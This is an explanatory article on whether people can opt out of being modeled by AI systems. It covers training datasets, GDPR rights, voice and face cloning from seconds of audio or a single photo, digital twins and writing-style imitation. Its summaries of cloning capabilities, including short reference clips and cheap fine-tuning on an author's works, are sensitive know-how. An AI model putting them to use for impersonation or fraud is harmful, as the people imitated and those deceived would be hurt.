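# Can individuals opt out of being modeled by AI systems?

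## The different ways an AI system can model a person

An AI system can model a person in four ways. It can learn from data about them, recall facts about them when given their name, infer something they never disclosed, or imitate their face, voice, opinions or writing. Companies, public bodies and private individuals use AI systems for some of these purposes, often without the person's knowledge. A defense that stops one may not stop another, so whether an individual can opt out depends on which of the four they want to stop.

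Suppose a librarian has never been in the news. Her employer's website shows three photographs of her, a local history society has posted a forty-second video of her speaking, and she has written for years on a gardening forum under a username. A company could collect the photographs and posts and train a model on them, along with billions of other items. Someone could type her name into a chatbot and ask where she was born. A stranger could paste her forum posts into the same chatbot and ask for the author's age, town and income, none of which she has mentioned. Anyone with the video could generate a recording of her voice saying something she never said.

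### Training and the companies involved

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, divides the life of a model into development and deployment in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Development includes collecting data and training, and deployment covers all later use. During training, software feeds the model examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers on the connections of its network, until it gives the right output most of the time. The trained model contains mostly statistical relationships, and in general nobody can open it and find a particular person's photograph stored inside. A developer can later fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as one person's voice recordings. A user can also give the finished model a reference sample, such as a photograph or a sound clip,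 without changing the weights.

Different organizations usually carry out these steps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the route for CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. In the librarian's case, her employer would upload the photograph, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web, would store the page in its archive. The dataset's curators would extract the image's address and caption, and a hosting company would distribute the list. A developer would then download the images and train a model for other people to use. No one would need to contact her at any point. CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring faces, but the blurring is optional, and Hong and colleagues estimated from a sample of 0.1% of the dataset that the tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. They also estimated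 that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés.

When data passes through many parties, it is hard to know whom to ask to remove it. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because the dataset held only links.

### Recall and inference

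A model trained on a dataset cannot necessarily produce facts about every person in it. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool that let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, associated with their full names. Each participant picked three attributes from a list of fifty. The tool then gave the model unfinished sentences about the named person and ranked its completions. Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct. The share was about 94% for sex or gender and roughly three quarters for eye color and native language, but only 4% for birth dates and zero for height. These figures may overstate what the model can produce from a name alone, because the fragments it had to complete included the first two letters or digits of the true answer, mixed in with random ones. Someone who knew only the name could not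 have supplied that hint.

Birth dates can help show whether a model is recalling facts about a person, because they can't be inferred from a name. At least 83% of the birth dates GPT-4o gave for a hundred famous people were right, so it had evidently retained them from its training data. It mostly had not retained birth dates for ordinary people. It seems to have inferred much of what it got right about them from their names, since its accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for the rest. Accuracy was also 61% for facts that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32% for other facts, which suggests recall. But this difference could also reflect guessing, because sex, the easiest attribute to guess, was also one of those most often online. Occupation was online for 83% of the people who tested it, but the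 model got it right for only 7%.

This matters for the librarian because an answer based on her name would stay the same even if everything about her were removed from the training data. A correct answer may also come from outside the model. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, notes in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a chatbot may add web search results or material from a separate knowledge base to the model's output. In that case, a person who complains to the model's developer may be contacting the wrong company.

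Inference in the fuller sense starts from data that someone supplies. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites 2023 work by Staab and colleagues in which language models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The writer of the posts need not have been in the training data. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about people whose data was not used in training. A job applicant ranked by a screening model is one example. Hong and colleagues call the person a model draws conclusions about the "model subject" and the person whom the training data describes the "data subject." The same individual can be both.

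Laws that regulate data collection are also poorly suited to inference. If a shop uses software to infer from ordinary purchases that a customer is pregnant, as the American retailer Target did with a teenager, the customer has not disclosed a pregnancy and had no chance to refuse.

### Imitating someone who was never in the training data

The older way to copy a particular voice or face is to fine-tune a model on many samples of it, which makes the person part of the training data. Current systems can do it without fine-tuning. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that modern systems clone a voice from a reference clip of three to ten seconds. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) describes cloning each speaker's voice from a single recorded utterance, with no fine-tuning on that speaker.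 Both papers use cloning to improve speech recognition. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) describes how image models can likewise make new pictures of a person from one or a few photographs.

"Zero-shot," in the titles of the two voice papers, means that the model can handle a speaker it was not trained on, because it has already learned from other people how voices differ. OmniVoice, the system in the paper on children's speech, learned from 581,000 hours of recordings in many languages. After that much training, a short clip is enough to specify a new voice. For faces, an encoder turns the photograph into numbers that represent the person's identity, and those numbers steer the image generator. *DVI* (2025) calls such methods "tuning-free" because the encoder extracts the identity in a single pass at the time of use.

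So a trained model can imitate someone who was never in its training data. Even if the librarian had kept every photograph, post and recording out of every training set, such a voice system could still imitate the librarian's voice from the history society's video, which is four times as long as the longest clip it needs.

### What an opt-out would have to achieve

The phrase "opting out of AI" can refer to at least four different results.

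| Way of being modeled | When it happens | What a successful opt-out would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training | During development, or later fine-tuning | No developer trains on her data, and developers that already have done so retrain or withdraw the model |
| Recall | When a user asks about her by name | No system supplies facts about her, whether from its weights or from a search |
| Inference | When someone gives a system data about her, or about people connected to her | Nobody derives the fact she withheld |
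| Imitation | When someone supplies a reference sample or fine-tunes a model on her | Nobody produces a likeness that she has not agreed to |

Opting out of one kind of modeling does not opt a person out of the others. If a chatbot company blocks answers about the librarian's name, it has dealt with recall in one product, but her forum posts may remain in the training data for that product and many others. Inference is unusual because there may be no record of an answer for her to object to until somebody asks a question about her.

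Even for one way of modeling a person, an opt-out can be real or nominal. A meaningful opt-out has to work against parties who do not cooperate, last over time, and be manageable for an ordinary person.

Many existing opt-outs depend on the cooperation of whoever is doing the modeling. A website can publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid, but Hong and colleagues describe the protocol as legally unenforceable and note accusations that AI crawlers ignore it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in the business publication Raconteur, compared AI with handguns: a person can decline to buy one, but "you can't choose not to get shot by one." The comparison suits inference and imitation, where the person doing the modeling may be an ex-partner or a fraudster. It suits training less well, because the developers of large models are mostly identifiable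 companies that a court or regulator can reach. An opt-out can therefore work without cooperation by technical means, if the material is out of reach, or by legal means, if somebody can find the offender and impose a penalty.

How long an opt-out lasts depends on existing copies of the data and on new models. CommonPool draws on web archives from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began blocking AI crawlers, and by 2025 users had downloaded it and its smaller subsets more than two million times. Because the dataset consists of links, removing a photograph from its original page prevents later downloads, and about a fifth of the links that Hong and colleagues tried in April 2025 failed. But removal doesn't affect copies that earlier users already hold, and a successful request doesn't cover a picture that a colleague uploads the following year.

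Most critics of opt-outs focus on the burden they place on the individual. To opt out, the librarian must learn that the dataset exists, find herself in it and ask for removal, then do the same for datasets she has not heard of. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whose work Hong and colleagues draw on, argues that people face too many notices and hidden inferences to make an informed choice about each.

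### Consent, objection and erasure

Legal systems differ in whether a person must agree before their data can be used (opt-in) or the use is lawful until they object (opt-out). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules close to both, and it covers both public and private information about identifiable people.

The GDPR requires any organization that handles personal data to have a legal ground for doing so. One ground is consent, an opt-in that the person may withdraw at any time. An AI developer that scrapes the web has no practical way to ask everyone, so the ground that matters most to it is legitimate interest, which requires no consent. The EDPB sets out three conditions for using this ground. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and building a conversational assistant may qualify. The use of personal data must be necessary, with no less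 intrusive way to reach the same end. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. For this last condition, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect, including whether they have any relationship with the developer and whether they know their data is online. The librarian, whose employer posted her photographs and who has never dealt with the developer, would have a fair argument on both points.

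Where a developer relies on legitimate interest, the person has a right to object under Article 21. This right is weaker than an ordinary opt-out because the person must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the developer may refuse if it can show compelling grounds that override them. The EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before any data is used, as an extra safeguard developers might adopt, and says it goes beyond what Article 21 requires.

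The right to erasure, in Article 17 of the GDPR, lets a person demand deletion of their data in listed circumstances, such as when the organization had no lawful ground for using it. This right also has limits. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and feasibility of compliance. An organization normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two more months. Both rights apply to the training dataset and, if the model itself contains personal data, to the model as well. Proposed changes to the GDPR could alter some of these rules.

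On paper, these rights bind even unwilling developers, since regulators can fine them or order them to erase a dataset or a model. But the GDPR exempts purely personal or household use, which may cover someone who clones the librarian's voice at home and shares the result with nobody. The rights are also awkward to use. A developer often cannot tell whose data it holds. If it says so, the librarian can send it a username or a photograph to help it find her data. Among the participants in Staufer and Morehouse's study, 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them, and nearly 70% had questions about the process of requesting this, most often how to submit a request.

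Americans have fewer legal rights to invoke. More than twenty US states have comprehensive privacy laws, but the lawyer Ali Jessani writes in *AI and consumer rights* that these laws generally give no broad right to opt out of AI training. California's law lets residents ask a business to delete their data or to stop selling or sharing it. However, Hong and colleagues explain that the law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds and excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person made public. If the librarian lived in Sacramento, her posts on an open gardening forum would probably be excluded.

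## How much data it takes to copy a face or a voice

Voice cloning usually works the same way as copying a face from a photograph. An encoder reduces the voice sample to a list of numbers, and a generator trained on many other people's speech produces new speech that matches those numbers.

### From hours of speech to seconds

Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google described this design for speech in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They trained an encoder on noisy recordings of thousands of speakers to decide whether two clips came from the same person, a task called speaker verification. To do this well, the encoder has to produce similar numbers for clips of the same speaker, whatever the words, and different numbers for clips of different speakers. The researchers then fed these numbers into a separate network that turned text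 into speech. With only seconds of audio from a new speaker, the system could read other text aloud in an approximation of that person's voice.

The sample can be this short because the generator has already learned from other people's recordings how each sound is pronounced, where pauses fall and how pitch rises in a question. These things vary fairly little between speakers of the same language. Software trained on one person's recordings alone would need enough of them to cover all of this, but here the sample only has to show how the speaker differs from others. A few seconds of speech contain a good deal of that information.

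Early systems still copied unfamiliar voices badly. Microsoft's VALL-E was the next large advance, mainly because it used far more data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, whereas earlier systems had used dozens of hours from one speaker or hundreds of hours from several. VALL-E also had no separate speaker encoder. Software converted a three-second sample into a string of codes, and the model predicted which codes would follow if the same speaker then read the new text.

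To measure likeness, researchers usually pass two clips through a speaker-verification network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar voices. VALL-E's clones scored 0.580, compared with 0.337 for the best earlier system and 0.754 for two real recordings of the same person. When the team withheld the sample from the first stage of prediction, the score fell from about 0.58 to 0.24, so much of the likeness depended on those three seconds. The clones were less convincing for people with varied accents, who were poorly represented in the audiobooks. Raters gave these clones 3.81 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 4.29 for real recordings.

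### What current systems need

By January 2026, anyone could download and run a model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, over eighty times as much as was used for VALL-E. One version scored between 0.71 and 0.82 for similarity to the original voice, depending on the language, and beat the commercial services MiniMax and ElevenLabs in all ten.

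Other recent models have similar scores. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) compares several on a common test and reports scores from 0.67 to 0.74 in English and from 0.74 to 0.78 in Chinese. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports 0.70 in English and 0.77 in Chinese on the same test, and its model doesn't need a transcript of the sample, as some other systems do.

Comparing these figures with VALL-E's is not a reliable way to measure progress since 2023, because the score depends heavily on the network used to compute it. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) scored one set of clones with three networks and got 0.77, 0.94 and 0.87.

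Their paper also shows how easily cloning can be added to a model built for something else. They started with a model that generates video with sound from a written description, with no control over whose voice it produces. After they added one small layer and trained the model a little further, it could imitate a speaker from a short clip. It scored higher on all three networks than the five cloning systems they compared it with, though it made more mistakes in the words. A rule aimed only at specialized voice-cloning products would therefore miss some systems that can clone voices.

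Longer speech samples produce closer voice clones, but only up to a point. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated similarity at 3.87 out of 5 for clones made from two seconds of speech and 4.03 for clones made from eight, with nearly all of the gain in the first six seconds. *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish system, reports a larger effect. In a test of only four speakers, similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to about 0.65 with twenty or thirty. With a full minute, the system's speech became garbled.

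Recording quality matters more for some systems than others. Moderately loud background noise made the Turkish system skip between 29% and 49% of the words. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports similarity scores of 0.74 to 0.77 from noisy, echoing or unclear samples, but treats scores from such poor samples as only a rough guide. The librarian therefore can't count on a bad microphone at the history society to protect her. To prevent copying by withholding her voice, she would have to keep even a few seconds of clear speech, less than a voicemail greeting, from anyone who might misuse it.

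### Whether listeners can tell

A fraudster needs a clone that convinces people, which a similarity score doesn't measure directly because it compares lists of numbers. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the recording was paid $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recount the episode in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, for which they tested the same company's service. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, using each person's responses to two prompts, and recruited 604 listeners.

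About half of the listeners judged whether the same person was speaking in pairs of clips, without being told that some voices were artificial. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) later ran a larger test of the same kind, with 1,290 listeners and 100 public figures. They made each clone from a single recording, about twelve seconds long on average. The table gives the share of "same person" answers.

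| Study | Two real recordings of one person | A real recording and a clone | Real recordings of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | 100% | 83% | 11% |
| Tang and Groh (average) | 69% | 59% | 26% |

The two studies differ less than they appear to in the table. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. When both clips came from the same recording, the share of "same person" answers rose to 91%. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one dataset, probably under similar conditions. In both studies, the share of "same person" answers for clones was more than three quarters of the way from the share for similar-sounding strangers to the share for another real recording of the person.

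Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener failed to pick out the speaker's name from a short list. Earlier research they cite found that people match familiar voices more accurately, so the librarian's sister might detect a clone that would fool the librarian's bank.

Barrington and colleagues separately tested whether cloned voices sound human. The other half of their listeners heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

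Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. They ran three experiments with 50 listeners each, using 40 real voices and clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. In one experiment, listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real voices. In another, which also included artificial voices not modeled on any particular person, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners called only 39% of those generic voices human, so they could recognize some artificial speech even though they could not reliably pick out the copies of real people.

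However, Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, real and cloned, and those sounds can help listeners spot a clone. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, left them in. They played three listeners a real recording from a meeting and a clone saying the same words, and asked which was real. The listeners chose the clone in 27% to 36% of rounds for Qwen3-TTS, depending on how it used the sample, and in 9% or fewer for three other systems. A perfect clone would have been chosen in 50%. The listeners said that the clones lacked background sounds and kept too steady a pace, and two also noticed a lack of breathing. Three listeners are too few for precise figures, but the cues they named are plausible.

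These results are consistent if a clone is easier to spot beside the original than alone. Someone who answers a call from a supposed relative has no original to compare it with, and a poor phone line may hide the missing breaths. Software did no better than the listeners in Baroudi and colleagues' study. A widely available detector, trained on data from 2019, flagged as fake 1% of one set of Qwen3-TTS clones and 17% of the real recordings they imitated. A newer detector might do better.

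### Faces, and a voice from a photograph

A single photograph can be enough to copy a face. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes a model that turns a still image into a video of up to fifteen seconds, with sound. In ByteDance's own evaluation, experts gave the model an average of 3.31 out of 5 for preserving the source image, the highest of six models, and rated 39% of its videos at 4 or above. The rating covers the whole image, so it is only a rough guide to how well the model copies a face. Evidence on whether viewers can spot fakes is mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people could not tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, but in one large study of fabricated political speeches, viewers were right at least 80% of the time.

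The AI video tool Seedance 2.0 became controversial in February 2026 when Pan Tianhong, the founder of the Chinese video channel MediaStorm, reported that it had turned a picture of his face into a video with a voice very like his own. He said that he had supplied no recording or text, yet "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face," as the Chinese broadcaster CGTN quoted him. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the tool also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

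ByteDance suspended the feature within three days of the tool's release. According to the news site TechNode, the operators of Jimeng, the app that offered the feature, said they would no longer accept realistic photographs or videos of people as reference material. Anyone who wanted a digital avatar would first have to record their own face and voice in a live check.

The model may have inferred the voice from the face. Seedance generates picture and sound together, and a model that learns from videos with sound can pick up which kinds of voice tend to go with which kinds of face. A photograph gives clues to a person's sex and age, and so to the likely pitch of their voice, but much weaker clues to accent or manner of speaking. Still, a voice of roughly the right type can pass for a match. When Tang and Groh paired different people, the two shared a sex, an age bracket and a broad speech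 community, and listeners took them for the same person in a quarter of their answers. Pan knows his own recorded voice far better than those listeners knew the speakers, but he was not comparing voices blind.

Alternatively, the model may have reproduced Pan from its training data. He has published many videos that show his face while he speaks. If ByteDance trained on them, his photograph could have prompted the model to reproduce what it had retained, as a famous name can in a chatbot. The office is the best evidence for this, because unless the photograph showed some of the room, an accurate copy must have come from another source. The view from behind is weaker evidence, since a model can reasonably guess what someone's back looks like from their hair and build.

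Recall therefore seems the more likely explanation, but one man's demonstration is not enough to establish this. None of the three news reports includes a similarity score, the result of a blind listening test, or information on whether Pan's videos were in the training data. A better test would use photographs of people whose voices have never been online and ask listeners to match the generated voices to the real ones. If listeners did no better than they could by judging age and sex alone, inference would be unlikely to explain a match as close as the one Pan described.

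If the model recalled Pan, keeping his videos out of its training data would have prevented the imitation. In that case, a model probably couldn't imitate the librarian, whose only video is obscure, from a photograph alone. If the model inferred Pan's voice, a photograph might be enough to imitate anyone, and keeping the librarian's recordings out of training would not protect her.

Either way, ByteDance could respond quickly because people were using the model through the company's own apps. The restrictions it announced limit what users may upload but do not remove whatever the model has learned. Alibaba could not do the same with Qwen3-TTS because people who have downloaded the weights can keep cloning voices on their own computers.

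## How much data it takes to imitate someone's opinions, writing and work

A person's opinions are harder to sample than their voice, so researchers who want to copy them usually start by asking the person a great many questions. They then give the answers to a language model and tell it to respond to new questions as that person would. A model set up this way is called a digital twin.

### Opinions from a two-hour interview

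The best-known test of digital twins is reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford. They recruited 1,052 American adults, roughly matched to the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and their views on social issues. Participants then completed a personality questionnaire and the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger.

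The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate the speaker, and asked it the survey questions.

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, and it would be odd to expect a twin to match someone better than they match themselves. The participants therefore repeated the survey two weeks later, and the researchers measured the twins against that consistency:

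normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats

Suppose the librarian answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 68% and its normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The first version of the paper reported a normalized accuracy of 85% for twins built from interviews, and many people have since repeated the figure as if it were the share of answers the twins got right.

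A later abstract of the paper, under its original title, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave normalized scores of 83% for interviews and 74% for demographic details alone. The latest version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its abstract gives raw accuracy. The right-hand column below divides each raw average by 79.5%, the participants' own average consistency.

| What the prediction is based on | Raw accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
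|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The second row is the baseline for the others. Giving the sample's most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the participants as individuals, would score 75% on the normalized scale. Knowing demographic details such as a person's age, race and party adds about one point of raw accuracy. The interview adds ten points, which is half the distance between the baseline and the person's own consistency. Adding survey answers raises this to two thirds. The twins had therefore learned a good deal about individuals, but considerably less than "85%" or "92%" suggests.

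A fraction of each two-hour transcript provided most of the benefit. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes and 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy even less, to 68.7%, so the twins relied mainly on what people said rather than how they phrased it. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves was no more useful than demographic details.

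Part of this is simple retrieval. The researchers estimated that the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions, even after the team removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For about four in ten, the interview contained clues from which the model could infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is the attribute inference described earlier, applied to many questions at once.

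Interviews also improved the twins' predictions of personality. The correlation between predicted and actual trait scores rose from 0.73 with demographic details to 0.83 with interviews, compared with 0.95 when people retook the questionnaire. But interviews did not help predict choices in the games played for money. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins built from interviews were off by 0.28 on average, the same as guessing that everyone would make the average choice. People describe their values in an interview, but they may not know or say what they would do with real money at stake.

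In an article from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Park compared the twins to a good friend or a therapist who can predict how someone will answer. That comparison seems fair for survey questions, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that matching recorded answers is a narrow test. The Stanford team did not test whether a twin could pass for the person in conversation, let alone with someone who knows them well.

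### Twins that stay close to the average

A team at Columbia University found much weaker results when it asked twins about a wider range of subjects. It started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset built by Toubia and colleagues from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and preferences. The first twins built from it looked about as good as Stanford's. They averaged 71.7% accuracy on questions held back from them, which was 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

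Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or how they felt about hiring algorithms. The researchers put the same questions to each person's twin and to versions of the model that were given only the person's demographic details or no information about them.

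They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833. The full twins, which had hundreds of answers about a person, averaged 0.748. Versions with only fourteen demographic facts averaged 0.746, and versions with no personal information averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The full twins were therefore 0.014 more accurate than versions with no personal information, and their 0.002 advantage over the demographic versions was not statistically detectable.

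The twins do somewhat better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographic details and 0.08 for twins given no personal information. So the extra data helped the model tell people apart, but only a little. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

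When most people give the same answer, a model can be highly accurate with almost no information about the individual. If 90 of 100 gardeners on the librarian's forum would refuse to sell their posts to an AI company, a model that predicts "refuse" for everyone is right 90% of the time. But it can't identify the other ten, so if the librarian is one of them, it is wrong about her on a question where she differs from most of the forum.

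A model can also get better at ranking people without getting more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a full twin might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss by one point each time, but only the twin's predictions show which person feels less in control. An advertiser deciding whom to target may need only that ranking.

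The Columbia twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it was meant to represent. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

Later studies found similar problems. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average result while revealing little about which people departed from it, and neither newer models nor more detail about each person reliably fixed this.

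The subject matter is a more likely reason for the better results of Stanford's twins than the model. The Columbia team also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.23. An interview about someone's family, work, faith and politics covers many of the same topics as the General Social Survey, while a personality test has little bearing on whether someone will share a given news story. Park and colleagues say that collecting such data is worthwhile only if it fits the questions that will be asked later.

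The Stanford researchers also repeated one of the Columbia tests on their own survey data. A twin with only demographic details agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. A twin with the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. On familiar subjects, a twin with enough relevant data can therefore be closer to the person than to the average. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behavior, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

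All of these people cooperated. Stanford's participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and the librarian could decline to take part. But she could still be modeled if the material she has already left online can replace the interview.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by having four models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. Having the posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. Predictions for people with unusually high or low scores often stayed near the middle of the scale. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so a current model might infer more from the same posts. Still, everyday posts seldom answer the questions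 an interviewer would ask, and years of advice about tomatoes may reveal less about the librarian's politics than 24 minutes of direct conversation.

Refusing an interview therefore makes a would-be copier less accurate, but doesn't bring the accuracy anywhere near zero. On the General Social Survey, a model given only the librarian's demographic details would be expected to get about 60% of her answers right, and she can hardly keep her approximate age, sex and region secret from everyone.

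### Writing in someone's style

Writing style has no single correct answer to check against, so researchers usually score imitations with authorship-verification software. It estimates whether two texts have the same author, much as a speaker-verification network compares two voices.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six GPT-4o-era models on 400 ordinary writers in *Catch Me If You Can?*. For each test, they reduced a text the person had written to a neutral summary. They then gave a model the summary and five other samples of the person's writing, and asked it to write the text in that person's style. As a control, four of the models also worked from the summary alone. The table shows how often the software judged the result to be by the same author as the original.

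| Kind of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The software accepted most of the texts imitating journalists and office workers even when the model had never seen the person's writing (second column), so the almost perfect results in the first column overstate how well models can imitate them. The software was probably responding to the subject and genre conventions, which the model already had from the summary and its training. The five samples raised the acceptance rate by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of writing, and using as many as ten made little further difference.

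This is poor evidence of imitation, but not very reassuring about fraud. If a work email contains little that is personal, someone pretending to be the librarian's manager may not need to know how the manager writes. The librarian's forum posts are closer to the Reddit and blog samples, where people write more freely and the models did worse.

Tests published in 2026 have mostly confirmed that a few samples are not enough to imitate someone's writing. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January of that year on 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their unusually consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. For each reviewer, the model received three reviews totaling about 2,100 words and then had to review a different kind of product in the same style. Claude Opus passed the authorship check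 in 2.5% of attempts and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%, while GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed.

Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5% of cases, largely because it copied. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, while two sets of reviews by the real authors shared only 58. Telling the model not to copy only reduced the number to 690. Copied sentences might still fool someone who half remembers the librarian's phrasing, but they don't show that the model can write a new sentence as she would.

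*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found an even wider gap for 50 bloggers. When a language model imitated a blogger after seeing five real posts, its posts scored 0.508 for similarity to that blogger's writing. Posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626, and two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756. The imitations were therefore less similar to the blogger's writing than another blogger's posts were, because the model's own style dominated. Sawant, the sole author, tested two fairly small open-weight models, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

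None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may imitate better. Those models can recognize a writer's style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. But recognizing a writer is a different task from imitating them convincingly, and how accurately a model recognizes someone depends on how much of their writing it was trained on.

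### Fine-tuning on a writer's complete works

Models can do much better with far more text and further training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had language models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Each excerpt was at most 450 words long. Readers saw one human and one AI imitation, both unlabeled, next to a passage by the real author, and chose the imitation that better captured the author's style.

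In the first round, the models worked from a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the style. The trained writers, who also served as expert judges, strongly preferred the human imitations. General readers had no clear preference.

For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the original passage from the description. This time the expert judges chose the AI's version as closer to the author about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the excerpts from the first round and 3% of those from the second.

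Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost a median of $81 per author and at most $276. Imitations of authors who had written more were not noticeably better, so even the smaller collections seem to have been large enough.

Readers compared the AI's work with other people's imitations, so the result does not show whether they could tell it from the author's own. A 450-word excerpt also cannot show whether a model could sustain the style for a whole book. The reversal is still striking, because the same general approach had failed with 20 passages in a prompt. Fine-tuning probably worked better because it changes how the model tends to write as well as its instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that it removed many of the clichés that had made the earlier versions recognizable as AI.

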